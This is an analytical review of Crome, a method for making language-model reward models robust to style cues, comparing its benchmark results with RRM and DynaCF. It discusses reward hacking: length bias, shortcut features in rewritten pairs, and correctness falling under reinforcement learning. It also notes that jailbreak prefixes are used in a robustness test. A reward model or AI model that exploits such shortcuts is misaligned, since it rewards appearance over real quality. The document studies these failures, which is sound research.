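Srivastava and colleagues trained their main reward models on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriting model. They started from Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, language models released in 2024 with roughly 9, 7 and 2 billion parameters. They built a pairwise and a Bradley-Terry reward model from each, and compared plain training, RRM and Crome for all six combinations. RRM's training set was about as large as Crome's, so Crome didn't have the advantage of more examples.

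They trained each 9B model three times and averaged the results:

| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, plain | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
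| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

The pairwise averages for Crome and RRM varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, so luck in training doesn't explain the 5.3-point gap. The four parts count equally in the average, so Safety contributes 3.1 points of the gap and Reasoning 1.8.

In the Bradley-Terry version, Crome's lead shrinks to 2.0 points and comes entirely from Safety. On the other three parts, RRM averages 86.9% and Crome 85.9%. Crome scores 3.3 points lower than RRM on Chat-Hard, well outside the variation between runs. This is a problem for the method, because degraded pairs should teach a reward model to reject the attractive but wrong answers in that part.

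The smaller models had one training run each:

| Base model and version | Plain | RRM | Crome | Crome's lead over RRM on Chat-Hard | Crome's lead over RRM on Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18 | 82.04 | 83.15 | −3.07 | +6.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 | −0.99 | +6.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75 | 66.23 | 70.69 | +6.25 | +7.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 | +4.28 | +9.93 |

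Crome has the highest average in all six comparisons and beats RRM on Safety and Reasoning every time. It trails RRM on Chat in five of the six and on Chat-Hard in three.

The 2B results deserve less weight. The plain pairwise model scored below 50% on three of the four parts, so its training had largely failed. Liu and colleagues trained a plain reward model from the instruction-tuned version of the same small model, using their own, much larger set of preference pairs. It scored 71.01%, slightly above the 70.69% of Crome's pairwise model.

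Liu and colleagues' results also help to explain Crome's lead over RRM, which is largest in the parts where RRM helps least. On the 2B model, RRM raised Chat-Hard accuracy by 6.5 points but left Safety unchanged and lowered Reasoning by 2.2. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because borrowed answers teach the model to use context, which matters less for safety and reasoning answers. In the pairwise 9B comparison, RRM lowered Safety accuracy, so Crome's gain there is 12.4 points over RRM but 9.7 over the plain model.

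In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, Srivastava and colleagues claimed slightly larger gains, of up to 5.4 points on average and 13.2 and 7.2 in single categories. But the preprint's table has the same scores as the conference paper's, and those scores support only the smaller gains of 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1 reported in the conference paper.

### What the Safety score measures

Many Safety items pair a refusal with a harmful answer. For the prompt "How do I plan a kidnapping?", Crome's model picked the refusal, while RRM and the plain model picked step-by-step instructions.

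For other items, the right answer is less clear. One user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence, and the benchmark counts a refusal as correct. All three reward models scored the draft above the refusal, and many people would also prefer the draft. The Safety score therefore depends partly on whether a model favours refusals in the same cases as the benchmark.

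Srivastava and colleagues attribute some of the Safety gain to Crome's upgraded answers, which they believe refuse harmful requests more often. They had GPT-4.1 pick out the UltraFeedback prompts about illegal acts, violence and similar subjects. Refusals made up 17.2% of the originally preferred answers to these prompts and 21.3% of the upgraded answers. But the standard deviations across three samples were 9.5 and 13.3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out the rejected answers that were upgraded, so it can't show whether upgrading added refusals.

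### Altered versions of the test

Averaged over three runs, the pairwise 9B models score 59.97% on reWordBench with plain training, 64.68% with RRM and 72.71% with Crome, a gain of 8.0 points over RRM. Srivastava and colleagues' headline gain of 9.1 points comes from scores they give elsewhere, 73.07% for Crome and 63.92% for RRM, which are probably from single runs.

Their reconstruction covers 23 kinds of alteration, and Crome beats RRM on 21 of them. The median lead is 5.6 points, and four alterations account for much of the average gain. Three of these put a jailbreak, a text designed to get a chatbot to comply, before a harmful request, and Crome leads on them by 28 to 51 points. In the fourth, the correct and incorrect mathematics answers swap formats. Crome leads there by 24.5 points, which suggests that it relies much less than RRM on the typeset boxes around correct results.

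Crome's worst result is a loss of 31.1 points on programming items in which each answer has the other answer's code pasted after its own. Both answers then contain the same two programs in opposite order, and only the first takes effect, so the reward model has to identify it. The pairwise model trained with Gemma as the rewriting model also lost heavily on these items (17.7 points), but the Bradley-Terry model didn't. Srivastava and colleagues offer no explanation.

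The Bradley-Terry 9B model leads RRM by about 4 points on average but trails it on seven alterations. With the smaller base models, Crome's average lead ranges from 3.0 to 8.4 points.

A model can score well on altered items because it scored well on the originals, so Srivastava and colleagues also measured how much of its accuracy each model lost when the items were altered. The pairwise Crome model lost 19.8%, RRM 21.5% and the plain model 21.8%. These losses are close, so Crome's better reWordBench score comes more from its higher accuracy on RewardBench, which has the original items, than from greater stability.

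### When the right answer is the short one

To test for length bias, Srivastava and colleagues selected the RewardBench items in which the correct answer is shorter than the wrong one. They used three minimum gaps, measured in tokens:

| Correct answer shorter by at least | Items | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1,105 | 65.25 | 68.60 | 83.08 |
| 50 tokens | 970 | 64.38 | 67.99 | 83.20 |
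| 100 tokens | 761 | 63.54 | 67.74 | 83.24 |

Crome leads RRM by 15.5 points on the items with the widest length gap. The plain model's accuracy falls as the gap grows, as expected of a model that rewards length, while Crome's stays the same. This is the most direct evidence that Crome's model can avoid preferring a wrong answer because it is long.

Some of the lead may again come from the Safety gain, though. The selected items probably include many from the Safety part, because a refusal is much shorter than a harmful answer such as a kidnapping plan. A breakdown of the results by part would show whether this is so, but Srivastava and colleagues don't give one.

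The test also can't distinguish a model that ignores length from one that prefers short answers. Crome could have taught this preference, because Gemini sometimes named conciseness as a quality. Testing items in which the correct answer is longer would show whether it did. Crome's high overall accuracy makes a strong preference for short answers unlikely, but a mild one is still possible.

### Choosing among a chatbot's answers

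To test whether Crome improves a chatbot's answers, Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B-IT write N answers to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. The pairwise reward models compared the answers in random order, each new one against the best so far. GPT-4 then judged Crome's choice against RRM's.

With four answers to choose from, Crome's choice won 28.0% of the time and RRM's 14.1%, and the rest were ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. Crome's lead grew because ties became rarer, as more answers gave the two reward models more chances to differ. Among the prompts with a winner, Crome won about two thirds however many answers there were.

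WildGuardTest measures safety with both harmful and harmless prompts. In the table, "harmful" is the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, and "refused" is the share of harmless prompts that the chatbot declined. Lower is better for both.

| Answers to choose from | Harmful, plain | Harmful, RRM | Harmful, Crome | Refused, RRM | Refused, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.76 | 32.47 | 32.18 | 7.39 | 7.58 |
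| 8 | 38.49 | 38.24 | 36.42 | 6.10 | 6.97 |
| 32 | 42.11 | 41.70 | 39.39 | 6.30 | 6.01 |

Crome has the lowest harmful rate at every N, and with 32 answers it beats RRM by 2.3 points without refusing more harmless requests. But its harmful rate still rises from 32% to 39% as N grows. If Crome reliably preferred refusals, the rate would fall, because a larger set of answers is more likely to contain a refusal. Crome slows the rise caused by selecting high-scoring answers but doesn't stop it, which would be hard to predict from its Safety score of 87% on RewardBench.

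Srivastava and colleagues publish only a chart of the results for GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Crome's line is consistently the highest, but the chart's scale runs from about 85% to 89%, so the gains are at most a few points.

### Training a chatbot on the scores

They also used each reward model to train Gemma-2-9B-IT itself. In each of three rounds, the chatbot wrote four answers per prompt, and the reward model chose the best and the worst. They then used DPO to train the chatbot to prefer the best answer over the worst. This comparison also included ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length.

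AlpacaEval 2.0 compares the trained chatbots' answers with those of a reference model. Its judge tends to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the chatbot would win if length didn't affect the judge's choice.

| Reward model used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.4 | 77.7 | 3,572 |
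| ODIN | 41.5 | 38.5 | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2 | 79.6 | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9 | 78.5 | 3,445 |

The win rate of Crome's chatbot is 3.7 points higher than that of RRM's after correcting for length, but 1.1 points lower without the correction. Crome's answers are 9% shorter, so RRM's higher raw win rate may come from length alone. The 1.1-point difference is also weak evidence that RRM's chatbot is better because the results have no error bars.

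Crome's reward model seems to have kept a sizeable preference for long answers, despite its results on short correct ones. When Liu and colleagues used a plain reward model to choose the best of eight answers from the same chatbot, the chosen answers averaged 2,264 characters. Crome's chatbot writes answers about 50% longer. DPO can't be the whole reason, because the same procedure with ODIN produced answers averaging 1,866 characters, though ODIN did much worse on quality.

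### Lower scores on mathematics and exact instructions

RewardBench 2 usually offers one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing gets about 25%. On this harder test, Crome's lead over RRM falls to 1.6 points:

| Part | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.74 | 55.79 | 65.26 |
| Precise instruction following | 33.75 | 37.50 | 31.87 |
| Mathematics | 63.93 | 66.12 | 61.75 |
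| Safety | 54.89 | 57.33 | 66.67 |
| Focus | 58.59 | 75.15 | 73.94 |
| Ties | 77.94 | 79.90 | 81.86 |
| Average | 57.97 | 61.97 | 63.56 |

Crome's 9.5-point gain over RRM on Factuality is the kind of improvement the method should produce, since accuracy is among the qualities Gemini identifies most often. RRM scored below the plain model on Factuality, perhaps because answers borrowed from other prompts don't help a reward model learn to recognize false claims.

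Crome scores below both RRM and the plain model on Mathematics and on precise instruction following. These parts have only 183 and 160 items, and Crome trails RRM by eight and nine items respectively, so chance could account for some of the gap. But both results are consistent with how Crome makes its pairs. Rewrites with a large drop in quality give a reward model little training in spotting a single error in a calculation. The instruction-following items test exact requirements, such as a word limit, which Gemini's attribute lists can miss.

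The 7.1-point gain on RewardBench's Reasoning part may come mainly from code, given the Mathematics result. That part mixes mathematics with code, and Srivastava and colleagues don't report the two separately.

Crome also does slightly worse on new pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied its training pairs. Its pairwise model agrees with 74.02% of the held-out labels, compared with 74.55% for the plain model and 75.20% for RRM. Its Bradley-Terry model is also about half a point below the plain one. A model that has stopped using style cues would be expected to lose a little accuracy, because those cues help to predict UltraFeedback's labels. But the same loss would appear if Gemini's quality judgments differed from the labellers', and the accuracy figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

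### Whether Crome copies its rewriting model

Gemini 2.0 Flash is much more capable than Gemma-2-9B-IT. Perhaps Crome works only because the rewrites pass on Gemini's judgement. If so, a developer could skip the causal reasoning and have Gemini grade answers.

Srivastava and colleagues reply with a direct test. They had each rewriting model judge the RewardBench pairs itself and compared it with the reward model trained on its rewrites:

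| Model | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | 84.96 | 93.58 | 69.08 | 86.28 | 90.91 |
| Crome with Gemini's rewrites | 87.90 | 97.49 | 72.70 | 86.96 | 94.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT as judge | 82.96 | 93.85 | 66.45 | 86.08 | 85.45 |
| Crome with Gemma's rewrites | 85.20 | 97.21 | 68.75 | 83.51 | 91.13 |

Crome beats its rewriting model by 2.9 points when that model is Gemini and by 2.2 when it is Gemma, so it can't be only a copy of the rewriting model. However, this doesn't show that the gains come from the causal design.

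A third of the advantage over Gemini comes from Chat, where the plain reward model, which was trained without rewrites, already scores 97.90%. Crome learns from UltraFeedback's own labels as well as from Gemini, so it can outscore Gemini. On Safety, where Crome gains most over RRM, its model scores within a point of Gemini. When trained with Gemma's rewrites, it scores below Gemma. This pattern is consistent with Crome's Safety gain coming largely from the rewriting model's own judgement.

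The judges were also at a disadvantage because they had no list of attributes and no special instructions, while Crome's pairs were based on five attributes per prompt. Writing criteria beforehand helped the judge in *RubricBench*, so a fairer comparison would let Gemini use the attributes it wrote for Crome.

The experiments lack a control reward model trained on ordinary answer pairs labelled by Gemini. This control would use Gemini's judgement without any degraded or upgraded answers. If it performed as well as Crome, the rewritten answers would be unnecessary.

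Two other experiments suggest that the choice of rewriting model matters a great deal. With Gemma's weaker rewrites, Crome's lead over RRM falls by about half on RewardBench, to 2.6 points, and to 3.2 points on reWordBench. Crome's Chat-Hard score drops to 68.75%, below RRM's 72.04%. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that Crome will improve as rewriting models do. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowledge already in those models.

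The other experiment replaced the quality attributes with five style attributes: emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice. The average fell by about 4.6 points, which shows that the choice of attributes matters. But that drop would leave the score at about 83%, still above the plain model and no worse than RRM. So part of Crome's gain may not depend on targeting quality.

### Better preference data and larger budgets

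UltraFeedback is not the strongest dataset for training reward models. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20,000 prompts from a Skywork preference dataset. They list only the four parts of RewardBench, whose averages are in the first column:

| Data and method | Average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (20,000), plain | 78.7 | 61.51 | 75.54 | 81.81 | not reported |
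| Skywork (20,000), plain | 85.4 | 75.22 | 88.65 | 84.04 | 76.36 |
| Skywork (20,000), RRM | 88.6 | 82.13 | 90.14 | 87.44 | 79.70 |
| Skywork (20,000), Crome | 90.4 | 83.44 | 91.35 | 90.77 | 81.59 |

Crome still scores highest in every column when trained on Skywork, so its benefit isn't limited to UltraFeedback. But its lead over RRM shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.8, and from 12.4 to 1.2 on Safety. Switching to Skywork raised the plain model's score by 6.6 points, about as much as Crome did on UltraFeedback. The plain Skywork model also scores higher on reWordBench than Crome's UltraFeedback model. A developer with a weak dataset could therefore gain as much from replacing it as from adding rewrites, and then gain a smaller amount by adding rewrites to the new dataset.

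Crome's extra pairs cost money to write, so Srivastava and colleagues gave RRM more data too. RRM's RewardBench average rose from 82.53% to 82.76% with 25% more data, and was 82.55% with 50% more. When they cut Crome's training set by a third, Crome scored 85.95% on RewardBench and 73.66% on reWordBench. Crome makes better use of each example than RRM. However, the extra data was a poor use of RRM's budget, since RRM had already stopped improving. Spending the same money on Gemini's labels for ordinary pairs would have been a harder test.

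### Replications and newer reward models

No independent team appears to have rerun Crome, so nearly all the evidence for it comes from its designers. They also built the RRM baseline and reconstructed reWordBench.

*DynaCF* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, trains Bradley-Terry reward models on newer base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. It changes surface cues in the preferred answer with fixed rules, and for mathematics and code it keeps a rewrite only if elements such as numbers are preserved. Fixed rules avoid the off-target changes of a free rewrite, but they cover only the cues they were written for. The paper compares its models with plain Bradley-Terry models and published open-source reward models, but not with Crome.

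*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) provides the closest comparison with a newer system. It tested Rubric-RM-8B, a judge that writes criteria before choosing an answer, which scored 76.9% on most of RewardBench and 54.4% on RewardBench 2 without the Ties part. Crome's pairwise 9B model scored 87.8% on the full RewardBench and 59.9% on the same five parts of RewardBench 2. The two systems had different training data and the RewardBench items differ slightly, so the comparison shows only that Crome's scores are still respectable for a model of its size.

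Other newer models also have high scores, but these are harder to compare with Crome's. *CDRRM* reports an average of 88.3% across three benchmarks for its 14B model, after training the rubric writer and the judge on 3,000 examples each. *C2* reports 87.8% for a Qwen3-8B model on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices subtle differences in content while ignoring style. RM-Bench would be a good test of Crome's claims, but Srivastava and colleagues don't report a score on it.

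The tests of Crome also applied fairly gentle optimization pressure, with at most 32 answers to choose from or three rounds of DPO. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) ran full reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and tracked both the predicted reward and the share of correct final answers. With the baseline reward models, correctness declined to varying degrees during training, and in the worst case it diverged sharply from the predicted reward. Crome has not yet been tested this way, and the rising harmful rate on WildGuardTest is a reason to do so.

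## Whether both kinds of pair beat either alone

Crome supplements the original preference pairs with ties and with quality pairs, in which one answer has lost or gained a quality. To see what the ties contribute, Srivastava and colleagues also trained a reward model without them and three with other kinds of ties. Crome's irrelevant-query ties add 1.9 points to the RewardBench average, almost entirely through Chat-Hard. They don't improve the reWordBench score, but ties between two on-topic answers do. The paper has no reward model trained with ties alone, so it directly tests whether both kinds together beat quality pairs alone, but not whether they beat ties alone.

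### How Crome's alternative ties are made

Unlike irrelevant-query ties, the alternatives keep the original prompt and have a language model rewrite one of the answers.

For a paraphrase tie, the model rewords an answer, and the label marks the two versions as equally good. Srivastava and colleagues describe these as pairs in which style varies and content stays the same. But in their printed instruction, they ask for a paraphrase "while maintaining the style". If the model follows this, the blue-sky answer gets new wording but keeps its tone, layout and rough length. Such a pair can teach a reward model that word choice doesn't matter, but little about length or bullet points.

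A content-aligned tie starts from an original preference pair. The model brings the content of the worse answer up to the level of the better one and leaves its style alone. This takes two requests:

1. The model gets the prompt, both answers, and the quality attributes with their elements. For each attribute, it describes how the answers differ in content, without quoting them.
2. The model gets the prompt, the worse answer and this description. It rewrites the answer to match the content described for the better one, keeping the original structure.

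In the global-warming example, a content-aligned rewrite should add the heat-trapping explanation and the mention of other causes to the rejected answer, but not the preferred answer's introductory sentence. The two answers would then give the same information in different ways, so this pair is the closest in the experiment to one that differs only in style.

The second request doesn't include the better answer, which stops the model from copying its style but means the model has to rebuild the content from a summary. A summary is enough for adding a sentence about trapped heat, but less useful for fixing a line of code or a calculation. If the error remains, the tie label trains the reward model to treat a right and a wrong solution as equally good.

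A final version of Crome draws equally on irrelevant-query and content-aligned ties.

### Five versions of Crome

All five versions are pairwise reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The table gives their leads over RRM in percentage points. The four middle columns are the parts of RewardBench.

| Added to the original data | RewardBench average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
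|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality pairs only | +3.5 | +0.3 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Quality pairs and irrelevant-query ties | +5.4 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Quality pairs and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | +0.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Quality pairs and content-aligned ties | +3.4 | +0.6 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Quality pairs and a mix of irrelevant-query and content-aligned ties | +4.6 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

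Srivastava and colleagues write that every version with ties outperforms quality pairs alone. Their figures support this in five of the eight comparisons. On RewardBench, the paraphrase and content-aligned versions are 0.2 and 0.1 points worse than quality pairs alone, which is too little to count as a difference. On reWordBench, the irrelevant-query version is 1.1 points worse. That gap is doubtful too, because elsewhere the paper reports the same version's lead over RRM as 8.0 or 9.1 points, depending on the runs.

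Only the mix beats quality pairs alone on both benchmarks. Srivastava and colleagues chose irrelevant-query ties for Crome, which give the best RewardBench average. But a developer who cared equally about the two benchmarks would prefer the mix or the content-aligned ties. Each gains about 8 points when averaged over both benchmarks, compared with 6.8 for irrelevant-query ties and 6.4 for quality pairs alone.

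The RewardBench results seem to come from single training runs. The gains in the irrelevant-query row match the differences between one run of Crome and one of RRM, which averaged 87.93% and 82.53%. The gains in the abstract of the 2025 preprint match too, so Srivastava and colleagues probably took them from those runs rather than from the three-run averages in their main table, which give slightly smaller gains.

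### Why irrelevant-query ties help on Chat-Hard

Quality pairs alone account for all of Crome's lead over RRM on Safety and nearly all of it on Reasoning. Adding irrelevant-query ties lowers Safety by only 0.3 points and raises Reasoning by only 0.2, but it raises Chat-Hard by 7.7. Chat-Hard scores varied by less than a point between runs, so this gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

On Chat-Hard, the model trained with quality pairs alone scores about 65.0%, hardly better than a plain model's 63.4%, while RRM reaches 72.0%. The small gain from quality pairs alone is surprising, because degraded pairs should make a reward model better at rejecting Chat-Hard's attractive wrong answers.

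One possible reason is that quality pairs don't require a reward model to use the prompt. For example, if one answer about *The Chances* is accurate and the degraded version makes false claims about the plot, a model could rank them correctly by judging the claims alone. Many wrong answers in Chat-Hard are well written but miss the instruction, so a model has to compare them with the prompt to reject them.

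Suppose the same two answers also appear as a tie under the question about connecting electronic devices. A model that ignored the prompt would give the same score gap in both cases, so it couldn't fit both labels. To fit both, a model's scores have to depend on whether the answers address the question. Paraphrase and content-aligned ties don't create this conflict because they keep the original prompt.

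The scores fit this explanation. RRM and Crome, which both use ties between off-topic answers, score 72% to 73% on Chat-Hard. The mix, in which half of the ties are off-topic, scores about 71%, and the versions without off-topic ties score 64% to 67%. But no experiment tests the explanation directly, and the Bradley-Terry version of Crome trails RRM on Chat-Hard despite using these ties. Srivastava and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with Bradley-Terry models, so it is unclear how much the ties help those models.

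Some of the gain in the average could also come from having more training data. Srivastava and colleagues don't report how many pairs each version used, but if they simply left out the ties, the version with quality pairs alone had a smaller training set. That version averages 86.0% on RewardBench, almost exactly what Crome scored with a third less data. Judging by the averages alone, the ties might help no more than the same amount of any other Crome data. The Chat-Hard scores are evidence against that, since paraphrase and content-aligned ties also add data but leave most or all of the deficit.

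### What on-topic ties add

Content-aligned ties help most on reWordBench, where they raise the lead over RRM from 9.2 to 12.5 points. This fits the concern that irrelevant-query ties may teach a reward model to ignore style only in off-topic answers. The altered answers in reWordBench are mostly still on-topic, so a model that learned this would gain little there.

RewardBench and reWordBench share their underlying items, so a model that only became more accurate should improve on both. The content-aligned version gains 9.1 points more on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with 5.7 for quality pairs alone and 2.7 for the irrelevant-query version. The comparison is rough because reWordBench weights the items differently, but it suggests that content-aligned ties make the model's judgements more stable as well as more accurate.

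The content-aligned ties also cut the lead on Reasoning from 7.0 to 4.5 points. This is what we would expect if some of the rewritten solutions still contain errors but are labeled as ties anyway. Paraphrasing doesn't require the model to repair anything, and the paraphrase version keeps almost all of its Reasoning lead. It might therefore be sensible to use content-aligned ties for ordinary questions and leave them out for mathematics and code, though Srivastava and colleagues didn't try this.

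### Rewriting style attributes instead

The version of Crome that targeted five style attributes, such as length and fluency, apparently scored 4.6 points lower than Crome on average. It trailed by 7.1 points on Chat-Hard, 7.4 on Safety and 4.6 on Reasoning, and led by 0.7 on Chat. The chart's axis is labelled as accuracy relative to the plain model, but Crome's average lead over that model is more than 6 points, not 4.6. The values make more sense as gaps between Crome and the style version.

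This looks like a test of training on style alone, but what it tests depends on the labels, and the paper doesn't state how the pairs were labelled. There are two possibilities:

- **The labels were ties.** The pairs then taught the reward model to ignore five style attributes, and the result shows that this works less well than Crome.
- **One answer in each pair won.** An answer with its formatting removed, for example, would have been labelled worse than the original. The pairs then taught the reward model to value style, and the result shows only that misleading labels do harm.

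The second possibility seems more likely, because Srivastava and colleagues describe the experiment as changing the attributes and don't mention changing the labels. It could also explain why the style version still beats the plain model by about 2 points. Making an answer less fluent can make it harder to understand, and shortening it can remove facts. Some of the labels would then be right because the rewrite also damaged the content.

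The paper also doesn't state whether this version kept the irrelevant-query ties. With so much unclear, the experiment is poor evidence about style-only pairs.

### Two missing comparisons

The conference paper reports no reward model trained with ties but without quality pairs, and none trained with degraded pairs but without upgraded ones. The second gap matters to a developer who wants to create pairs only by making good answers worse. Srivastava and colleagues believe that refusals in the upgraded answers produced some of the Safety gain. If they are right, a model trained with degraded pairs alone would do less well on Safety.

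RRM can partly fill the first gap, because all its added pairs contain off-topic answers and none are quality pairs. The table shows scores from single runs of the pairwise 9B model. I calculated the third row from the leads over RRM.

| Added pairs | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain) | 80.6 | 63.4 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| Off-topic pairs (RRM) | 82.5 | 72.0 | 73.8 | 87.4 |
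| Quality pairs | 86.0 | 65.0 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Quality pairs and irrelevant-query ties (Crome) | 87.9 | 72.7 | 87.0 | 94.6 |

Off-topic pairs raise the plain model's average by 1.9 points and quality pairs raise it by 5.4. Together they raise it by 7.3, the sum of the two gains. The exact match is partly luck, since the gains don't add up as closely within each part, and the plain model's average varied by about half a point between runs. Still, the two kinds of pair seem to help in different areas. Off-topic pairs mainly improve Chat-Hard, and quality pairs mainly improve Safety and Reasoning.

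This evidence suggests that using both kinds of pair beats using either alone on RewardBench, but that neither kind makes the other more effective. However, part of RRM's gain may have come from its pairs with a winner, in which case ties alone would score lower than RRM.

### Correcting for style without quality pairs

*DynaCF* tries to reduce a reward model's dependence on style without adding quality pairs or ties. It keeps the original preference pairs but gives less weight to those in which the model's preference seems to depend on style.

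To find these pairs, DynaCF makes plainer versions of each preferred answer. Fixed rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. For mathematics, the rules remove greetings and introductions but leave the working unchanged. For code, they change the surrounding explanation and some comments. Each plainer version must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original for ordinary answers, 75% for code, and 85% for mathematics.

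Let m be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Let mₖ be the same gap after the k-th plainer version replaces the preferred answer. The pair's sensitivity to style is

s = average of |m − mₖ| + μ × share of plainer versions with mₖ < 0

The second term is an extra penalty for cases in which the rejected answer overtakes the preferred one. The weight of the pair in training is then

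w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose the preferred answer leads by 1.5 points, and its only plainer version, which has no bullet points, leads by 0.8. Then s is 0.7, and the pair gets 0.3 of its normal weight. If the plainer version had led by 1.4, the pair would have gotten 0.9 of its normal weight. Every pair gets full weight for the first 5% of training steps, and DynaCF recalculates the weights throughout the rest.

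In the two-weight model, DynaCF's approach of giving some pairs a lower weight reduces the push that ordinary pairs give to the style weight but, unlike a tie, doesn't push it back towards zero. The disadvantage is that the model also learns less about correctness from those pairs.

The training data came from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled preference dataset. The first four columns of results are from RM-Bench. In its Hard part, the worse answer has the more attractive style.

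| Reward model | Hard | Mathematics | Code | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, plain | 41.3 | 67.3 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 50.0 | 69.2 | 63.4 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain | 49.8 | 69.8 | 60.8 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 54.4 | 71.0 | 62.6 | 74.2 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

The Hard score rises by 8.7 points for the smaller model and 4.6 for the larger one, so correcting for style helps when style is misleading. The gains on mathematics and code are only 0.8 to 1.9 points, as expected from a method that adds no new examples of wrong answers. The larger model gains almost nothing on RewardBench 2, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

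In a further test with the smaller model, the study added the plainer answers to the training data, labelled as better than the original rejected answers. The average over the three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% with a small weight on these pairs and to 73.8% with a larger one. The rewrites were more useful for measuring style bias than as extra training pairs. This doesn't show that style-only ties would fail, because one answer in each added pair was still labelled as better.

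The timing of the measurement also mattered. Calculating the weights once, before training, gave an RM-Bench score of 66.4%, worse than plain training. Calculating them once after the initial steps gave 67.7%, and recalculating them throughout gave 73.1%. A reward model's style bias evidently changes as it learns. Crome's confidence filter runs only once, so it could keep some ties that correct a bias the new model doesn't have and drop others that it needs. This risk is smaller because the filter uses a baseline that has finished training.

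These results can't be ranked against Crome's because the base models and training data differ. The two methods could work together, since DynaCF reweights the original pairs and Crome adds new pairs, but neither paper tests the combination.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would train four reward models on the same number of pairs. Each would use the 60,000 original pairs and two blocks of 75,000 added pairs, for a total of 210,000, about the size of Crome's training set. The first block would contain either degraded pairs or ordinary pairs, and the second either ties or ordinary pairs:

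| | Second block: ordinary pairs | Second block: ties |
|---|---|---|
| **First block: ordinary pairs** | Neither | Ties alone |
| **First block: degraded pairs** | Degraded pairs alone | Both |

The ordinary pairs would be new answers to the same prompts, with the rewriting model choosing the better answer in each pair. The "neither" model would learn from these direct judgements, so it would also be the control that Crome's experiments lack.

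The results would show whether the two kinds of pair reinforce each other. The measure of this is

interaction = both − degraded alone − ties alone + neither

A positive interaction means that the combination gains more than the two separate gains added together. The model with two weights predicts this. In the three-round example, degraded pairs raised the number of extra words a wrong answer needed by 61 and ties raised it by 20, but together they raised it by 112. The combination could be the best choice even with an interaction of zero, as in the rough comparison with RRM.

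A developer could also make all 150,000 pairs the same kind. Two more reward models, one trained with 150,000 degraded pairs and one with 150,000 ties, would show whether that works better. The ties should include both irrelevant-query and content-aligned ones, because the two types help on different benchmarks. A seventh model, with half of the degraded pairs replaced by upgraded ones, would fill the other gap in Crome's ablation.

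Three runs of each model should be enough for the RewardBench average. If scores vary between runs by about 0.1 points, as Crome's did, the interaction has a standard error of 0.1 × √(4/3), or about 0.12 points, so an interaction of 0.3 points would be detectable. Chat-Hard scores vary by up to 0.9 points, so an interaction there would have to be about 2 points to be detectable. At Crome's training cost of $300 per run, the 21 runs would cost $6,300, plus writing and labelling the pairs.

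The experiment should also use each reward model to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning and track how many of its answers are correct, because benchmark scores may not reveal a small remaining preference for longer answers.

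## What a model can learn from degraded pairs instead of quality

A reward model can rank every degraded pair correctly without measuring quality, because any feature that reliably separates the originals from the rewrites is enough. The model could learn to give lower scores to text that sounds rewritten, or to text that is shorter. It could also learn to detect only glaring errors, or only the kinds of damage the rewriting model was asked to do. Any of these shortcuts would give high accuracy on new pairs from the same source, so detecting them requires tests designed for the purpose.

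### Marking down rewritten text

Because the rewrite is always labeled the worse answer in a degraded pair, a reward model could learn to give low scores to any text with the rewriting model's writing habits. A chatbot trained on those scores would then learn to avoid that model's phrasing.

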